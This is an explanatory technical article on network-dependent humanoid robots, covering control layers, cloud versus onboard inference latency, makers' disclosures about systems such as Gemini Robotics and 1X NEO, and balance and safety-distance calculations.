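# Humanoid robots that depend on a network: latency, outages and who can stop them

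## How a humanoid robot is controlled, and which parts can run on a remote computer

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is meant to work in places built for people. Electric motors move its joints. The Unitree G1, which several research groups use, has 29 of these motors. Software has to send each motor new commands many times a second. It also has to work out what the cameras show, what a person has asked for and where the hand should go next. Engineers usually divide this work among several programs that run at different speeds, and the slower programs pass goals to the faster ones.

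Some humanoids are controlled entirely by computers inside the body. Others rely on a computer or human operator elsewhere for part of their control, connected over Wi-Fi, a mobile network or a cable. How much this matters depends mostly on which decisions are made remotely. A computer in another building can decide which cup to pick up, but it is poorly suited to deciding how hard the left ankle should push.

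Robots were using remote computers before the current humanoids were built. In 2010 the roboticist James Kuffner gave a talk called "Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots" at a conference workshop, and the field has been called cloud robotics since about then. That same year, the DAvinCi project tested Hadoop, software for spreading large computations over many servers, with service robots. RoboEarth, funded by the European Union from December 2009 to November 2013, built a shared online store of maps, object models and task descriptions so that one robot could reuse what another had recorded. In 2013 researchers had a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, use Google's object-recognition service before it grasped objects. These systems mostly used remote computers for slow work such as recognising objects, planning and storing maps. Today a remote computer can also generate the robot's movements.

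### Where a program runs and how long its answer takes

*Onboard* means on a computer in the robot's body. An *edge server* is a computer at the same site, perhaps in a cupboard down the hall, and a *cloud server* sits in a distant data centre. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, use this division in an analysis of how quickly robot models can answer. They count *latency* from the moment the sensors capture the scene to the moment the robot receives the matching command. In their model it is a plain sum:

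latency = computing time + (network delay + message size ÷ bandwidth) for each transfer

The *round-trip time* is the part of the latency that the network adds in carrying a message out and an answer back. *Jitter* is the variation in latency from one message to the next. An *outage* is a period in which no usable answer arrives, whether the network, the server or the company behind the server has failed.

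### The layers, fastest first

Engineers give the speed of each layer in hertz (Hz), the number of times it runs per second. The rates in the last two rows below are order-of-magnitude estimates, not measurements.

| Layer | Typical rate | Information it needs | Can it run off the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current and joints | 200 Hz to 20,000 Hz | Angle, speed and current at one joint | No |
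| Balance | 50 Hz to 1,000 Hz | All joints, plus tilt and rotation of the body | By cable in laboratories, otherwise hardly |
| Movement generation | About 1 to 10 answers a second | Camera images, instruction, joint positions | Yes, if the robot can bridge the wait |
| Task planning and speech | Every few seconds | Words, a recent image, progress so far | Yes |
| Fleet management | Minutes to hours | Jobs, positions and batteries of all robots | Yes, normally on a server |

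The lowest-level program controls a single joint. It compares the joint's measured angle and speed with the target and corrects the motor in proportion to the error. *Tailoring Solution Accuracy for Fast Whole-body Model Predictive Control of Legged Robots* (Khazoom, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happens 20,000 times a second on the MIT Humanoid, a research robot. That leaves 50 microseconds for each correction. A signal in optical fibre travels about ten kilometres in that time, which leaves none for computing or the return trip. The sensors are already in the joint, so sending their readings elsewhere would bring little benefit.

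To keep the robot balanced, the controller reads every joint and a tilt sensor, then sets a target for every joint. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a control system for the G1, does this at 50 Hz. Khazoom and colleagues recompute a plan for the whole body at 90 Hz and fill in the points between at 1,000 Hz, and the robot maker Figure also reports 1,000 Hz in *Introducing Helix 02*. The rates differ this much partly because the lower-level joint controllers keep working towards the last target until a new one arrives. Still, a biped cannot wait long for a new target. The MIT Humanoid's feet do not tilt sideways, so it cannot balance on one leg by standing still and has to keep moving to stay up.

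Luo and colleagues ran their controller and motion planner onboard to shorten the feedback delay and make the timing more predictable. Other systems can run balance control on an external computer, but in these works they do so only over a cable. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a 50 Hz whole-body controller that runs either on the G1's own computer or on a PC connected by a network cable. In *SENTINEL* (2025), a single model turns language into joint targets on a desktop graphics card, also connected by cable. Two systems with a wireless link keep balance control on the robot. In *FRoM-W1* (2026), a workstation turns a sentence into a motion and the robot's computer carries it out. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), a workstation captures a person's movements and sends them over Wi-Fi 50 times a second,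 while the robot's computer keeps it upright.

The layer above balance control is the program that generates the movements of the hands and often of the whole body. In recent humanoids this is often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), an AI model that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Many VLAs answer with an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements that the robot carries out in order. The humanoid model *ω-0* (2026) takes about 0.14 seconds to produce an answer. It predicts 25 actions, and the robot carries out the first eight before taking a new picture. With *WholeBodyWAM* (2026), the robot carries out all 32 predicted actions at 30 a second, so it moves for just over a second based on one look at the scene, while a separate controller commands the legs. As Jiang and colleagues note, using more of each chunk makes movement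 smoother and reduces the number of requests. It also makes the robot slower to react when something in the room changes. If the VLA runs on a remote computer, a late answer need not halt the arm as long as actions remain in the chunk.

How easily a VLA can move to a server depends on its design. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes hierarchical humanoids, in which a vision-language layer passes goals to a learned whole-body controller, from end-to-end ones, in which one model goes from language to joint actions. In a hierarchical design, the obvious place for a network link is between the two layers. Luo and colleagues' VLA, for instance, sends the controller 78 numbers at a time in most of its tasks, 64 for the motion of the body and 14 for the hands. At four bytes per number, that is about 300 bytes, a trivial load for any network, though the camera images going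 the other way are much larger. An end-to-end model has no such division, so moving it off the robot also moves balance control off the robot.

Splitting the VLA itself between a server and the robot is probably a poor compromise. Jiang and colleagues calculated that running the large vision-and-language part on a server and the small movement part on the robot would usually be slower than running everything onboard, because the server has to send the robot megabytes of intermediate results.

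Task planning and speech can tolerate much longer delays. A planner breaks a request into steps, keeps track of them and talks to people. One of Figure's examples of such a step is "Carry the bowls to the counter", which doesn't specify where the robot should put its feet. People talking to a robot will accept a pause of about a second, which is long enough to use a large language model in a data centre. Fleet management is slower still. It assigns jobs to robots, schedules their charging and decides which software version each one runs. No single robot has all the information this requires, so it makes sense to run it on a server.

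### One instruction on its way down

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "put the cup on the shelf" to a humanoid whose VLA runs on an edge server. The fleet software assigned the robot to this kitchen an hour ago and is no longer involved. The planner turns the words into steps (walk to the table, grasp the cup, carry it over, set it down) and passes the current step to the VLA.

The robot's computer sends the server a fresh image and the joint positions, and the server returns a chunk of actions. The first actions in the chunk are already out of date because the robot kept moving while the server computed. *SENTINEL* divides the computing time by the duration of one action, rounds up, and discards that many actions from the start of the chunk. With 26 milliseconds of computing and 20 milliseconds per action, it discards two. Over a network, the calculation would also have to include the round-trip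 time, and jitter (variation in that time) would change the number of discarded actions from one chunk to the next.

As the arm reaches out, its weight pulls the body forward. The onboard balance controller detects the tilt and shifts the hips back without using the server. At the rates given above, in one second of reaching the VLA might run a handful of times, the balance controller fifty times or more, and each motor controller up to 20,000 times. Luo and colleagues had a G1 do something close to the whole errand. Under a VLA's control, it picked up a drill, put it in a box and carried the box to a shelf, succeeding in seven of ten trials.

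If the Wi-Fi drops while the cup is in the air, the robot finishes its current chunk and then has no further movements to make. A *watchdog*, which is a timer on the robot, triggers a set reaction when no valid message arrives in time. This reaction is the robot's *fallback*, and it might be to stand still with the cup, put it down or lower itself to the floor. In Luo and colleagues' system, when a stream of movements from an outside computer is interrupted, the software holds the latest frame and waits for more, while a monitor checks how fresh the data are. On any stop, the joints switch to damping, which means that they yield slowly instead of holding the pose or going limp. This is gentle for an arm, but a standing biped will presumably still end up on the ground as its knees yield.

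### Three kinds of dependence

"Cloud-connected" can mean different things when applied to a humanoid. One is that an AI model runs remotely, as in the kitchen example above. A *hosted model* is one that runs on its provider's servers and that the provider can change or withdraw. When the link fails, a robot that gets its movements from the remote model runs out of new ones within seconds, while one that gets plans from it runs out somewhat later.

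A person can also control the robot directly from a distance, watching video from it and sending movements back. This is called *teleoperation*. The operator's commands can enter the control stack at different levels. Luo and colleagues built one interface in which a headset, hand controllers and ankle trackers transmit the operator's whole-body pose. In another, the operator supplies the head and wrist positions, hand joint angles, a waist height and a walking command, and onboard software generates the steps. A late message should do less harm with the second interface, because the operator is not placing the feet.

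The remaining kind of network dependence involves no movement data. A robot may need a remote service before it will work, such as a login, a subscription check, a software update or a queue of jobs. Even with every AI model onboard, it can fail to start because a login server is down, or finish one job and never receive the next. This dependence is easy to miss because a maker can truthfully say that the AI runs in the robot. One humanoid can have all of these kinds of dependence at once.

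### Why send control away at all

Model size is the best-quantified reason to run a VLA on a remote computer. Jiang and colleagues calculated how many answers a second various chips could produce at most with π0, a widely used VLA with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and with enlarged versions of it. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a chip for robots, could produce 19 with the original and 2.1 with a version of 16.7 billion parameters. A version of 81 billion does not fit on the Thor, but a B100 chip in a data centre could run it at up to 9.6 answers a second. On a desktop card, a carefully tuned program reached 73 to 83 per cent of the calculated speed. The researchers work for NVIDIA, which sells both kinds of chip.

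None of this shows that a humanoid needs the larger model. Jiang and colleagues treat ten answers a second as acceptable, and Thor runs the original π0 faster than that. Figure's *Helix*, which covers an earlier version of the company's software, describes a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs at 7 to 9 Hz on low-power chips inside the robot.

Battery life and cost, like size, favor running the model on a server. Thor's power-saving memory moves 270 gigabytes a second, compared with 8,000 for the B100's. Using a server spares the robot from carrying a battery to power that chip, though the radio link uses some energy too. Several robots can also share one server and its cost. By the same calculation, a B100 could answer 314 π0 requests a second, enough in theory for about thirty robots each sending ten requests a second, provided their requests never overlap.

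Robots can share what they learn without a live link: they can record their work by day, upload it at night and get an improved model the following week. Human help during a task does need a live connection. Teleoperation sessions also become training data, and the drill-and-box task took 300 recorded demonstrations. Such recordings are scarce, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, and developers of humanoid VLAs supplement them with human motion capture, video and simulation.

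### Safe, useful, and under whose command

When the link fails, a humanoid's safety depends on its balance control, watchdog and fallback, which must all run onboard. A robot that sits down whenever a message is lost may be safe but get nothing done. One with a capable onboard model may keep working through an outage that lasts hours, but a remote supervisor cannot reach it during that time.

The question of who commands the robot arises even when the network link is perfect. Luo and colleagues' software accepts commands from a keyboard, a gamepad, virtual-reality controllers or a network stream, and lets the operator switch between them. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* describes a hand controller with a button for an emergency stop, which a person triggers deliberately and which overrides all other commands. In a laboratory, the person holding that controller is usually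 in charge. With a commercial robot, the owner, the maker, a hired operator and the provider of a hosted model may each have some means of starting, stopping or changing it, and they may not want the same thing.

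## What robot makers disclose about where the control runs

The XR-1 was an early humanoid built around a network connection. Its maker, CloudMinds, was founded in 2015 by a former head of China Mobile's research institute. The company showed the robot in Barcelona in February 2019 and promoted it as having its brain in the network. The body held the motors, the cameras and a unit that connected it to a data centre. AI models there interpreted the robot's video and audio, and human operators could step in when the models got stuck. CloudMinds relied on the new 5G mobile networks to carry data between the robot and the data centre quickly enough.

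CloudMinds filed for a New York stock listing in 2019 but did not complete it. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed firms. The business carried on in China as Dataa Robotics. Export controls would also have hurt a maker of fully self-contained robots, so this history is weak evidence about whether the remote brain worked.

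Later makers describe several other arrangements in their documents. Google, which supplies AI models to humanoid makers, has published figures for a model that runs partly in a data centre and partly on the robot.

### A model split between a data centre and the robot

In March 2025 Google presented Gemini Robotics, a VLA derived from its Gemini language models. According to the technical report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a large "backbone" runs in the cloud and processes the camera images and the instruction, while a small "action decoder" runs on the robot's own computer and produces the action chunk. Google says it split the model because one this large may not fit on a robot and may respond too slowly for real-time control.

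The backbone is a distilled model, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Google's engineers cut its response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The whole system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn raw camera images into a chunk of several actions. Because the actions come in chunks, the robot still receives a new one 50 times a second. It carries out 12 or 13 actions in those 250 milliseconds, and the decoder has to compensate for the delay.

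Google gives these figures as single values, without saying how far away the data centre was or how much the delay varied. It is unclear whether the 160 milliseconds include the trip over the network. Someone with a humanoid on home Wi-Fi can't use the figures to work out their own robot's delay.

Jiang and colleagues' argument against such a split applies when the whole model fits on the robot, but Google assumed it might not fit. Google also doesn't give the size of the message the backbone sends to the decoder.

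Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on half of 20 test tasks, and did better than two other models that ran locally. Those two ran on a workstation with a desktop graphics card, which is more computing power than most robots carry. The models also differed in design, so the result doesn't establish that the cloud made the difference. The tests used ALOHA 2, a pair of arms at a table, which can't fall over during a network delay.

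### The local version and the misplaced 250 milliseconds

Three months later, Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, announced a vision-language-action (VLA) model that runs entirely on the robot (*Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, 2025). She recommends it for tasks that can't tolerate delay and for places where the connection is patchy or absent.

The technical report gives the 250-millisecond figure for the cloud system, but The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* mistakenly reports it as the time the local model takes from perception to action. Neither Parada's announcement nor Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), a short specification from the same day, gives a latency figure for the local model. Parada promises only "low-latency inference". The local model may well be faster,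 because nothing has to cross a network, but a chip in a robot usually computes more slowly than a data centre. Google has not published the numbers that would show which effect is larger.

### What running locally costs in accuracy

Google published success rates for the cloud and local versions in tests that varied the scene's appearance, the meaning of the instruction or the movement required. The cloud model's rates ranged from 0.6 to 0.75, and the local model's from about 0.52 to 0.74. The best earlier local model reached between 0.11 and 0.36, so most of the gap between local and cloud models had closed.

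The gap was larger when the models had to learn new tasks. Google trained each model on seven more, such as zipping up a lunch box and pouring salad dressing, with fewer than 100 examples. The cloud model succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts and the local model in about 68 per cent. In the model card, Google writes that the two "performed similarly" on generalisation and on following instructions. That summary is generous, since the cloud model was ahead in every comparison that Parada published, and she directs developers with harder tasks to the cloud model.

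But the cloud model needs a working connection to achieve its score. If every attempt during an outage fails, it would lose its lead of 80 per cent to 68 once the link was unusable for 15 per cent of attempts. Few offices have connections that bad, but a warehouse with dead spots might. This calculation leaves out any harm from a robot that stops halfway through a task, which could matter more than the average success rate.

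Later comparisons are harder to interpret. In its account of the architecture, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planner and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that carries out the planner's instructions, but does not say which computer either model runs on. If told to pack a suitcase for London, for example, the planner would check the weather forecast and tell the VLA to put the rain jacket in. The VLA can also write out its reasoning in words before moving the robot, which helped with multi-step tasks but presumably made it slower.

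The 1.5 VLA clearly beat On-Device on three types of robot, including Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. The team warns that the comparison is not like for like. On-Device came out earlier, had less training data, and needs a separately trained version for each type of robot. The gap therefore reflects a newer training method and more data, as well as any limit imposed by the computing hardware a robot can carry.

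Google DeepMind's newer model, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, also had plenty of room to improve. Its product page lists average progress scores of 0.83 for familiar conditions, 0.70 for new tasks and 0.54 where the robot has to adapt its movements. These scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind released its current family of robot models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner called ER 2, a main VLA called Gemini Robotics 2, and a smaller VLA called On-Device 2. Google is clear about where the planner and the smaller VLA run, but much less clear about where the main VLA runs.

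ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning") takes in video, sound and text, and answers in text, which can include calls to programs that a developer has connected to it. It leaves the movement itself to whichever VLA the developer has chosen (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Developers use ER 2 through an API, which lets their software send requests to Google (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card, 2026). It is therefore a hosted model, and a robot that relies on it for planning needs a connection for every new plan.

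Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists two versions that developers can choose between. The standard version can write and run code but does not work with the Live API, Google's service for continuous two-way streams. The streaming version works with the Live API and can call a robot's functions, but it cannot run code. Google labels both as previews.

ER 2 is suited to slow decisions. The blog post *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture*, a secondary source, gives the streaming version's limit as one camera image a second. A cup that slides off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so the whole fall could happen between two images. Hansen and Xu tested how well the model identifies the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is accurate enough for starting the next step of a chore, but the coffee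 could overflow. They describe the model's latency only as below a second.

The same team also paired ER 2 with a person who controlled the robot remotely. The AI model chose the steps and the person supplied the movements, so the robot depended on both a remote model and a remote operator. ER 2 did better than its predecessor in this test, as it did with real and simulated VLAs.

The main VLA matters most for humanoids. Parada writes that Google's earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table, and that this one can control the whole body. In her example, an Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it a few steps to some shelves and puts it in a bin there. She does not say where the model runs. She also does not say whether it sets the leg joints itself or sends walking commands to a separate balance controller on the robot.

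The main Gemini Robotics 2 model probably runs at least partly on a server, as the first Gemini Robotics did. Google DeepMind's family page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, describes the local model as a "lightweight version" of the main one, and *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* calls the main vision-language-action (VLA) model a cloud model. None of this is a statement by Google about where the model runs, and a computer at the same site as the robot would also fit the description. If the model runs on a server and only sends walking commands, a robot that loses the link has no destination but can still balance. If the model sets the leg joints from the server, losing the link could make the robot fall.

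Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, presents On-Device 2 as the version for robots without a reliable connection. In her announcement, Parada writes that the intelligence of the new family "can also run locally on-device". The model card, also titled *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), is much narrower in scope. Google tested the model mainly on standing two-armed robots and excluded the risks of whole-body control from its assessment. The card also lists weaknesses with tasks unlike those in training and with robots that have many joints, which include humanoids with five-fingered hands.

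The humanoid abilities that Google advertised in July belong to the main VLA, and nothing in the card suggests that a robot would keep them after switching to On-Device 2.

It is harder now than in 2025 to tell how much accuracy a robot loses by running its model locally. Google compares On-Device 2 only with its predecessor. With the most training data that Google tried, On-Device 2 succeeded in 75.6 per cent of attempts on a robot made by Dexmate, against 33.3 per cent for the older model. On the SO101, a low-cost arm, the figures were 53.3 and 6.7 per cent. Google DeepMind calls the model "competitive" with larger ones on familiar tasks but gives no number. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* reports success rates for the main VLA ranging from 32 per cent for sweeping into a dustpan to 92 per cent for unscrewing a light bulb. On-Device 2 and the main VLA were tested on different tasks and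 different robots, so their scores cannot be meaningfully compared.

Outsiders can do little to fill the gap, because Google gives On-Device 2 only to selected testers. However, *CLIFT* (2026) adapted a local Google VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device, to the Unitree G1 humanoid. The VLA controls the arm and hand joints, the walking speed and the direction the robot faces, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. Each action chunk covers 1.6 seconds, and the VLA plans the next one only after the robot has finished the current one. So even with no network involved, the robot can carry on for up to 1.6 seconds before the VLA reacts to anything new.

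A robot running On-Device 2 may still need the network for one of the safety checks Google DeepMind recommends. The company advises developers to put several layers of protection around the model. Low-level controllers should handle collisions, balance and force, and the hardware should have its own safety mechanisms. An embodied reasoning model should judge whether an action makes sense, for instance whether an object is safe to hand to a child. Google's current model of this type is ER 2, which developers reach through an API. A robot that loses its connection can keep moving under On-Device 2, but without this check unless the developer has installed a local substitute.

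Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 can halt a humanoid when a person comes near. But in the model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. That seems to cover almost any busy home or factory. Together, the documents imply that ER 2 is an extra precaution and that the robot needs another way to stop that does not depend on it.

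### NEO, Figure, Optimus and Unitree

1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, in October 2025 and planned to make the first deliveries in the United States in 2026. NEO carries a Jetson Thor, the NVIDIA robot chip from the calculations above. 1X assigns the safety-critical functions to this onboard computer, so by design they should not need the internet. For chores that NEO has not learned, 1X offers sessions in which a remote human "Expert" guides the robot. This is a form of teleoperation and requires a connection. During an outage, NEO might therefore remain safe but be unable to do the job its owner bought it for.

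Figure's description of Helix shows that the AI models run on the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* reports that the part of Helix that generates movements runs at 200 Hz, and Helix 02 adds a faster layer for balance. Figure 03, which the company presented in October 2025, has a fast wireless link for uploading recordings that Figure uses to train its models. Losing that link should delay training but not stop the robot's current work.

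At a public presentation in September 2022, Tesla described the computer in Optimus's torso as hardware adapted from its cars, with Wi-Fi and a mobile data connection added. This hardware would allow the robot to work alone, but does not guarantee that it will. When Optimus robots served drinks at a Tesla event in October 2024, press reports said that remote staff were guiding part of what they did. Guests could not have told how much from looking at the robots or their specification.

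Where the Unitree G1's control runs depends on the version. Unitree lists an eight-core processor for the basic model and an additional NVIDIA Jetson Orin module for the version aimed at researchers. Both have Wi-Fi and can receive software updates remotely, which also matters for security. A buyer who wants to use a large VLA must choose where to run it, and the research groups described earlier made different choices with the same robot. Their designs, including the one in *CLIFT*, don't show how Unitree's own software behaves.

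### Design intent and behaviour when the link fails

Documents like these are good evidence of what a maker intended. If Google writes that the backbone runs in the cloud, there is little reason to doubt it. If a maker says an onboard computer handles the safety functions, others can later test that claim. Limits on use are also informative, because a company has no marketing reason to invent them.

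The makers' descriptions are much weaker evidence of what a robot does when the connection drops. Parada writes that the first On-Device model "ensures robustness" where there is little or no connectivity, but the scores published with that claim measure task performance and include no trial in which someone cut the network. A buyer of a cloud system would want to know how long the watchdog waits before it triggers the fallback, what the fallback is when the robot is holding a full cup, and whether the robot resumes by itself when the link returns. The latency and accuracy figures above don't include this information.

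In the table, "not disclosed" means that Google's launch post and family page leave the point open.

| System | On the robot | Over a network |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMinds XR-1 (2019) | Motors, cameras, connection unit | AI models and human operators |
| Gemini Robotics (March 2025) | Action decoder | Backbone in the cloud |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device (June 2025) | Whole VLA; works without a data network | Not needed for the VLA |
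| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | Only the programs that it calls, such as a local VLA | Planner, through Google's API |
| Gemini Robotics 2, main VLA (July 2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (July 2026) | Whole VLA; whole-body control outside its tested scope | Not needed for the VLA; ER 2 if used as a safety check |
| 1X NEO | Safety-critical functions, on a Jetson Thor | Human "Expert" sessions |
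| Figure, Helix and Helix 02 | Vision-language model (as described for Helix in 2025) | Upload of recordings from Figure 03 |
| Tesla Optimus (as presented in 2022) | Computer adapted from Tesla's cars | Wi-Fi and mobile data connection |
| Unitree G1 | Eight-core processor; Jetson Orin in the research version | Software updates; other uses depend on the buyer |

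## Calculations: how long a humanoid can wait and how long a remote answer takes

Whether a program can run on a server depends on how long the robot can manage without a new command and how long the command takes to arrive. Robot makers publish little about either. Simple physics gives a fair estimate of the first, and researchers have calculated and measured the second.

### Balance

Engineers often reduce a standing robot to a single mass on a weightless leg, like a broom balanced on a palm. In the *linear inverted pendulum*, the version they use most, the mass stays at one height and the body neither gains nor loses spin. Caron (2026), in *Koopman DCM*, writes its motion as

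acceleration = (g ÷ h) × (c − z)

Here g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), h is the height of the centre of mass and c is its horizontal position. The *centre of pressure*, z, is the point under the feet where the ground's push acts. Once the centre of mass is ahead of z, it accelerates forwards and moves further ahead.

A robot can also be in trouble while its mass is still above its feet, if the mass is moving fast enough. The *capture point* takes both position and speed into account:

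capture point = c + speed × √(h ÷ g)

A robot that steps exactly there comes to a stop. While the capture point lies under the foot, the robot can also recover without a step, by pressing down with its toes until the centre of pressure is ahead of the capture point. If the centre of pressure stays where it is, the distance between the two points grows exponentially:

distance after t seconds = distance at the start × e^(t ÷ √(h ÷ g))

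The pendulum's time constant is √(h ÷ g). For a centre of mass at 0.9 m, it is about 0.30 s, so an error doubles roughly every 0.21 s.

If a nudge sets the body moving at 6.6 cm/s, the capture point is 2 cm ahead of the centre of pressure. The table shows how this distance grows if no correction comes. The last column uses a formula from *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) for the hardest push a robot can take without stepping. Its values assume that the foot ends 10 cm ahead of the centre of pressure, and they give the push as the speed the body picks up.

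| Time without correction | A 2 cm error becomes | Hardest push without a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 2.0 cm | 33 cm/s |
| 20 ms | 2.1 cm | 31 cm/s |
| 100 ms | 2.8 cm | 24 cm/s |
| 250 ms | 4.6 cm | 14 cm/s |
| 500 ms | 10 cm | 6 cm/s |

After half a second the capture point has reached the toes, and the robot has to step or fall. There is less room sideways. If the edge of the foot is 5 cm away, the capture point reaches it in 0.28 s with the same initial error of 2 cm. Halving that error adds only 0.21 s.

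The model assumes that the centre of pressure never moves after commands stop, which is only a rough approximation. If the robot is standing still with stiff ankles, leaning forwards presses the toes down and corrects part of the error without any new command. A robot in mid-stride probably does worse, because it lacks the command that places its next foot. The model also ignores arm swings and bending at the hips. Caron estimated the growth rate from an hour of data on a real biped with wheels for feet and got 3.3 to 4.2 per second, depending on a training setting. That corresponds to time constants of 0.24 to 0.30 s. These are of the same order of magnitude as the model's, although the machine differs from a walking humanoid.

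Balance control therefore belongs on the robot. The danger is the occasional network message that arrives half a second late or not at all. A walking robot that misses such a message might fall, whereas an arm might pause. The average network delay is not the obstacle, since a fast server over good Wi-Fi can respond in about 8 ms by the calculations below, and an error grows by less than 3 per cent in that time.

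Commands such as "walk forwards" or "turn left" can come from further away. If a turn arrives 273 ms late, a robot walking at 1 m/s overshoots by 27 cm, but its own balance controller keeps it upright.

### Movement near people

Standards for industrial robots contain a formula for how far a moving robot must stay from a person. It appears in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, absorbed that specification. With constant speeds, the *protective separation distance* is

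S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at speed v_r. T_r is the reaction time, from the moment a sensor could first detect the person to the moment the robot starts to brake. T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers in that time. C allows for an arm that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and Z for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

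The formula comes from work on industrial arms, so applying it to a biped is an extrapolation. For example, it holds only if the robot can brake without toppling.

Suppose a humanoid is walking at 1 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed usually assumed when the system doesn't measure the person's speed. The robot reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.5 s, covering 0.25 m while stopping, and C and Z add up to 0.3 m. These values are invented but plausible for a robot that detects people with its own sensors. The required distance is 0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.61 m.

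Every extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 m, because both parties keep walking. If the robot sends its images to a server and the order to stop arrives 100 ms later than an onboard decision would, the distance rises to about 1.9 m. In the worst case, the link fails just before that order arrives, and the robot keeps walking until its watchdog times out. A half-second watchdog raises the distance to 3.2 m. A one-second watchdog raises it to 4.5 m, which is more space than most kitchens have.

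Slowing the robot to 0.3 m/s helps only a little, because the person still approaches at 1.6 m/s and the distance between them shrinks by 1.9 m for each second of delay.

Action chunks can add to the reaction time T_r even when the link is perfect. If a robot with the 1.6-second chunks of *CLIFT* relied on its VLA alone to notice people, the chunk could add more than 4 m to the distance at walking speed. If a separate sensor on the robot triggers a protective stop by itself, T_r no longer includes delays from the link, the watchdog or the chunk, so the distance stays at 1.6 m however slow the server is.

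### Calculated response times for each location

The most systematic figures come from VLA-Perf, a program that Jiang and colleagues at NVIDIA used for their calculations in February 2026. For each operation in a model, it calculates how long the chip would take to do the arithmetic and how long it would take to fetch the data from memory, and uses the longer time. It then adds these times together, along with the network delay. The test case is π0 controlling two arms with three cameras.

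| Where π0 runs | Connection to the robot | Calculated latency |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor in the robot | None | 53 ms |
| B100 server on site | 10-gigabit cable | 3 ms |
| B100 server on site | WiFi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 server on site | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 server on site | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 in a nearby data centre | Cable | 23 ms |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G | 273 ms |

In every row, computing on the B100 takes only about 3 ms, so nearly all the rest of the delay comes from the network. In the last row, 4G adds 25 ms each way and the long-distance connection adds another 100 ms each way. Uploading the camera images takes most of the remaining 20 ms.

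Jiang and colleagues found that remote inference (running the model on a server) is usually faster than running it on the robot's onboard chip, the Thor, mainly because memory speed limits all three parts of π0 and the Thor's memory is slower. A B100 in a server finishes about 49 ms sooner than the Thor, so the server is faster if the network adds less than that. WiFi 7 adds about 5 ms and 5G about 25 ms, but 4G adds 70 ms, which makes the onboard chip faster. Even an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, is faster than the Thor when it is on site and connected over Wi-Fi.

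The larger the model, the longer the network delay can be before a server answers more slowly than the robot. This table converts the calculated answer rates into milliseconds. The last column is the robot's time minus the server's, which is the network delay at which the two would be equally fast.

| Model size | Jetson Thor | B100, without network | Break-even network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters (π0) | 53 ms | 3 ms | About 49 ms |
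| 9.1 billion | 256 ms | 14 ms | About 240 ms |
| 16.7 billion | 476 ms | 25 ms | About 450 ms |
| 81.3 billion | Does not fit | 104 ms | None |

A model with 16.7 billion parameters would respond faster from a data centre than from the robot's own chip, even if the data centre were distant and the connection were 4G. Memory of past events has a similar effect. A version of π0 that takes 1,000 earlier moments into account would need 768 ms on the Thor and 85 ms on the B100. The larger models are hypothetical, though.

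A robot using 4G and a distant data centre gets 3.7 answers a second if it waits for each answer before asking again. If it keeps sending requests without waiting, it gets about 50 a second, but each answer is still based on the room as it was 273 ms earlier. In that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 44 cm. Jiang and colleagues warn that acting on old images may make the robot's actions worse.

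VLA-Perf computes a best case. It gives each network one fixed delay and leaves out jitter, lost packets and outages. The server handles a single robot, so requests never queue. The calculation also leaves out legs, as well as the time that cameras and motors take, because that time varies so much between robots. The figures are useful for comparing chips and connections, but they are a poor guide to the delay of any particular humanoid.

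### Measured response times

Measurements for the Thor in later papers from 2026 differ widely. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed π0 at 448 ms on the Thor and 70 ms on an RTX 4090, before applying its own improvements. VLA-Perf had calculated 53 and 31 ms, so its estimates were too low by a factor of more than eight for the Thor and about two for the RTX 4090.

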